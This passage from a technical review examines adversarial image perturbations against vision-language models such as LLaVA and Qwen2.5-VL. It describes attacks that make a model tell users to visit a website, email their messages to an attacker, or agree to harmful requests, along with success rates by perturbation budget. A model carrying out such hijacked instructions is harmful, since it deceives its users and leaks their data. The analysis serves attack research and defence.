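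Attacks that succeed under teacher forcing often succeed in free generation too. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations with teacher forcing, then tested them in free generation on a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters, using instructions that the attack had not used. One goal was to make the model output a fixed sentence directing the user to a website. The other was to make it output a longer template, a command to email the user's own message to the attacker. The output had to match the fixed sentence, or the template around the user's message, exactly.

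| Budget | Fixed sentence | Longer template |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% |

Later work has cited these experiments as evidence that the gap between teacher forcing and free generation widens as targets get longer. The template does have lower success rates, but Bailey and colleagues did not vary length alone, and they attribute the lower rates to the difficulty of reproducing the template exactly while also filling in the user's words.

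Two of their other results show more directly how a lower loss can fail to produce the intended answer. In attacks meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, the target was an opening sentence agreeing to help. Late in training, some images made the model write that sentence and then stop without helping. In a transfer test, an image computed on two models lowered the loss on a third from about 5 to between 3 and 4, but the success rate stayed at 0%. If this loss is an average per word, as is usual, a value of 3 means the model typically assigns each target word a probability of only about 5%.

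The choice of attack matters here too. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) could not use ordinary PGD to make LLaVA write chosen sentences. Their stronger optimiser succeeded on Qwen2-VL in 85 to 91% of cases, depending on the prompt.

### The coconut experiment

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, studied the gap on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 200 COCO photographs and a budget of 16/255. The target was always "A coconut.", chosen because it is far in meaning from every COCO category. The attack ran 500 steps of PGD against the image encoder with no text prompt, then another 500 with the captioning prompt and teacher forcing. Arokiaraj and colleagues sorted the images by the loss in the first stage and by whether the word "coconut" appeared in the model's free answer:

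| Group | First-stage loss | "Coconut" in the answer | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Below 0.5 | Yes | 38 |
| Gap | Below 0.5 | No | 9 |
| Resistant | 0.5 or more | Not part of the definition | 153 |

By this definition, the gap was uncommon, since 38 of the 47 images with a low first-stage loss produced the target word. The gap may also simply reflect a difference between runs, because the model had a prompt in the run that produced the answer but not in the run that produced the first-stage loss.

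The 153 resistant images may have resisted because the attack was weak. Zhang and colleagues' attack on visual tokens made Qwen2.5-VL confirm the target object for 96% of image pairs at half this budget. Their targets were photographs and they defined success differently, but 96% is far higher than 38 images in 200 (19%).

Texture did not predict which images the attack could corrupt. Object Texture Intensity had a correlation of −0.05 with the first-stage loss, and nine simple image features together explained only about 7% of the variation in that loss. The subject of the photograph seemed to matter more. Between 50% and 67% of the trucks and trains were susceptible, compared with none of the birds and beds, though a set of 200 images can't contain many of each.

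### Reading the intermediate layers

To find out where the attacks failed, Arokiaraj and colleagues used the logit lens, a method for translating a model's internal vectors into words. A language model has a final matrix W that converts its last vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ from an earlier layer ℓ:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

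Here "norm" is the rescaling that normally comes before W in the model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. Sorting the scores gives every word a rank, with 1 for the highest score.

The next table gives the average rank of "coconut" among the model's 152,064 vocabulary entries. The ranks for the original images are calculated from the shifts that Arokiaraj and colleagues report.

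| Group | Language model's input, original | Language model's input, attacked | Final layer, original | Final layer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (38) | 14,438 | 8,714 | 18,978 | 15,224 |
| Gap (9) | 12,532 | 10,258 | 20,404 | 17,172 |
| Resistant (50 of the 153) | 12,190 | 8,571 | 18,207 | 19,787 |

When the image vectors entered the language model, the attack had moved "coconut" up the ranking in all three groups. By the final layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than on the original images for the susceptible group, but 1,580 places lower for the resistant group. The resistant group's shift changed direction around layers 15 to 18 of 28. In a random pair of one susceptible and one resistant image, the susceptible image's final-layer shift favours "coconut" more about 79% of the time.

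Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all images by a similar amount. In their account, the language model then amplifies the corruption in susceptible images and suppresses it in resistant ones, probably because of its language prior.

### Problems with the evidence

For susceptible images, the shift in rank shrank from 5,724 places to 3,754, so the ranks show no amplification. The shift grew only in the gap group, from 2,274 places to 3,232. This group is the nine images whose vectors met the first-stage criterion without "coconut" appearing in the answer. The explanation predicts suppression there, so the result doesn't support it, though nine images are too few to settle the matter.

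The encoder's effect also varied, with the shift at the language model's input 58% larger for susceptible images than for resistant ones. Arokiaraj and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate the two groups using the vectors at that point. Given one attacked image from each group, it ranked them correctly 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the original images. They warn that this result is partly circular, since the first-stage loss that defines the groups comes from the same vectors. If the result holds, it suggests that the outcome can be partly predicted from these vectors before the language model processes them.

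The final-layer comparison has a selection problem. Images counted as susceptible only if the model wrote "coconut", so that word should rank better in the final layer for these images whichever part of the model was responsible. Their average rank for "coconut" is also strangely poor, at 15,224. A model that picks its highest-scoring word must rank "coconut" first when it writes it, so the ranks must have been measured at other positions or an earlier step, and their connection to the answer is unclear.

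The logit lens is less reliable for image vectors than for text. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that it could recover object names from image vectors in LLaVA-1.5, and extended the test to Qwen2-VL-2B. The paper calls the recovery surprising because the method relies on the model having learned to turn its vectors into the next word.

The logit lens can mislead. In *LatentLens* (2026), it returned "potato", a plausible next word, for an image vector whose closest match was "couch". It might similarly rank "milk" above "coconut" for a vector that represents a coconut. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), late layers often yielded punctuation and articles until the researchers removed a component common to text in general. A change in such a component could move "coconut" by thousands of places in the ranking without making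 the image look any more or less like a coconut.

### The constant rank of 3,488

Arokiaraj and colleagues also measured the rank of "coconut" with "A" already supplied as the first word. It was 3,488 for all 200 images, whether original or attacked. They call this an architectural constant and conclude that the attack fails at this single word. The following objections are inferences from the paper's numbers and do not appear in the paper.

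The rank was identical for 200 different photographs, which suggests that the measurement did not depend on the image. Photographs of a train and a bowl of fruit should give "coconut" at least slightly different scores, and even a slight difference would change the rank because thousands of words score close together. The logit-lens ranks for the same word did vary. A likely explanation is a programming error that left the image out or reused one stored result. In that case, the constant rank reflects the language model's response to the text alone, so it can't show that an attack failed to change the rank.

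The rank is also hard to reconcile with the near-zero loss that Arokiaraj and colleagues set out to explain. If 3,487 words are at least as probable as "coconut", its probability can't exceed 1/3,488, so its loss is at least 8.16. They suggest that the average loss hides the failure of one word, but the average over the three target words would be about 2.7 even if the other two had a probability of 1. They also found that the attack lowered the average probability of "A" by 0.25 to 0.33, which makes a loss near zero even less plausible.

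The researchers acknowledge that the evidence from the layers is correlational, because they could not get experiments that alter the internal vectors to work on this model. They tested one model and one target, and do not claim that the results apply to others.

### Does the encoder or the language model decide?

Other studies confirm that the language model doesn't simply repeat what the image vectors contain, although they used ordinary or recoloured photographs, not attacked ones. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers about the colour, material and shape of objects. They estimate that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had evidence for the right answer but didn't use it in 70% of these errors, or at least 61% after allowing for mistakes by their probe. The probe also uses the logit lens, but it compares "red" only with other colours, across all layers, so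 a general rise in punctuation would affect it less. In these errors, the information inside the model is correct and the answer is wrong, which is the reverse of the coconut puzzle.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues gave ten models images of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana. When a model answered "yellow", its internal vectors usually distinguished the blue banana from a yellow one about as strongly as when it answered "blue". Across seven models, how often a model followed the image correlated strongly with the final gap between the scores of the two answers (0.85), but only weakly with how strongly its internal vectors distinguished the colours (0.20).

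They also tested causation by activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. Copying the vectors from a run on a yellow banana into a run on a blue one switched 60 to 84% of the answers to the usual colour. Most of this effect came from the vectors at the image positions, and almost none from those at the text positions. The language model may select between competing answers, but changing the image vectors is a very effective way to change which answer it selects.

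Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* that models follow the image by default. They showed five models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pictures of objects in the wrong colour and asked what colour each object usually is. The 7B model gave the usual colour only 56% of the time. Answers giving the usual colour depended on 2.5 to 4.8% of the attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Disabling these heads changed 68 to 96% of the answers based on prior knowledge, but at most 7.5% of the answers about the image itself. If attacked images work the same way, the language prior will seldom keep the answer correct when a user simply asks what a picture shows.

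A prior also can't supply details specific to one photograph, such as two people standing beside a train, though it can favour "red" for a fire engine. If the model still describes those details correctly after an attack, the encoder's vectors must have kept much of the original content alongside whatever the perturbation added, so the image is only partly corrupted.

When an attack pushes the vectors far from the original, the answer usually changes. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, untargeted attacks on the encoder alone changed Qwen2.5-VL-3B's description in 93.7% of cases at a budget of about 13/255. Mei and colleagues cut captioning performance by 94.5% with VEAttack at much smaller budgets, also without using the language model.

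Work on defences also points to the encoder. Malik and colleagues found that adversarial training of a whole LLaVA model made it worse on both original and attacked images if its encoder was standard CLIP, but improved it if the encoder was already robust. They conclude that vulnerability spreads mainly through the encoder. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) also reports that a robust encoder improves resistance, especially if developers train the language model together with it. The language model can therefore add to this resistance, at least when it has learned to use robust image vectors.

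The experiment by Lietzow and colleagues suggests a direct test of the language prior's role. Researchers could take attacked images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still describes correctly and disable the attention heads that carry prior knowledge. If the answers then changed to the attacker's target, the prior had been keeping them correct. If they stayed correct, the original content had more likely survived in the image vectors.
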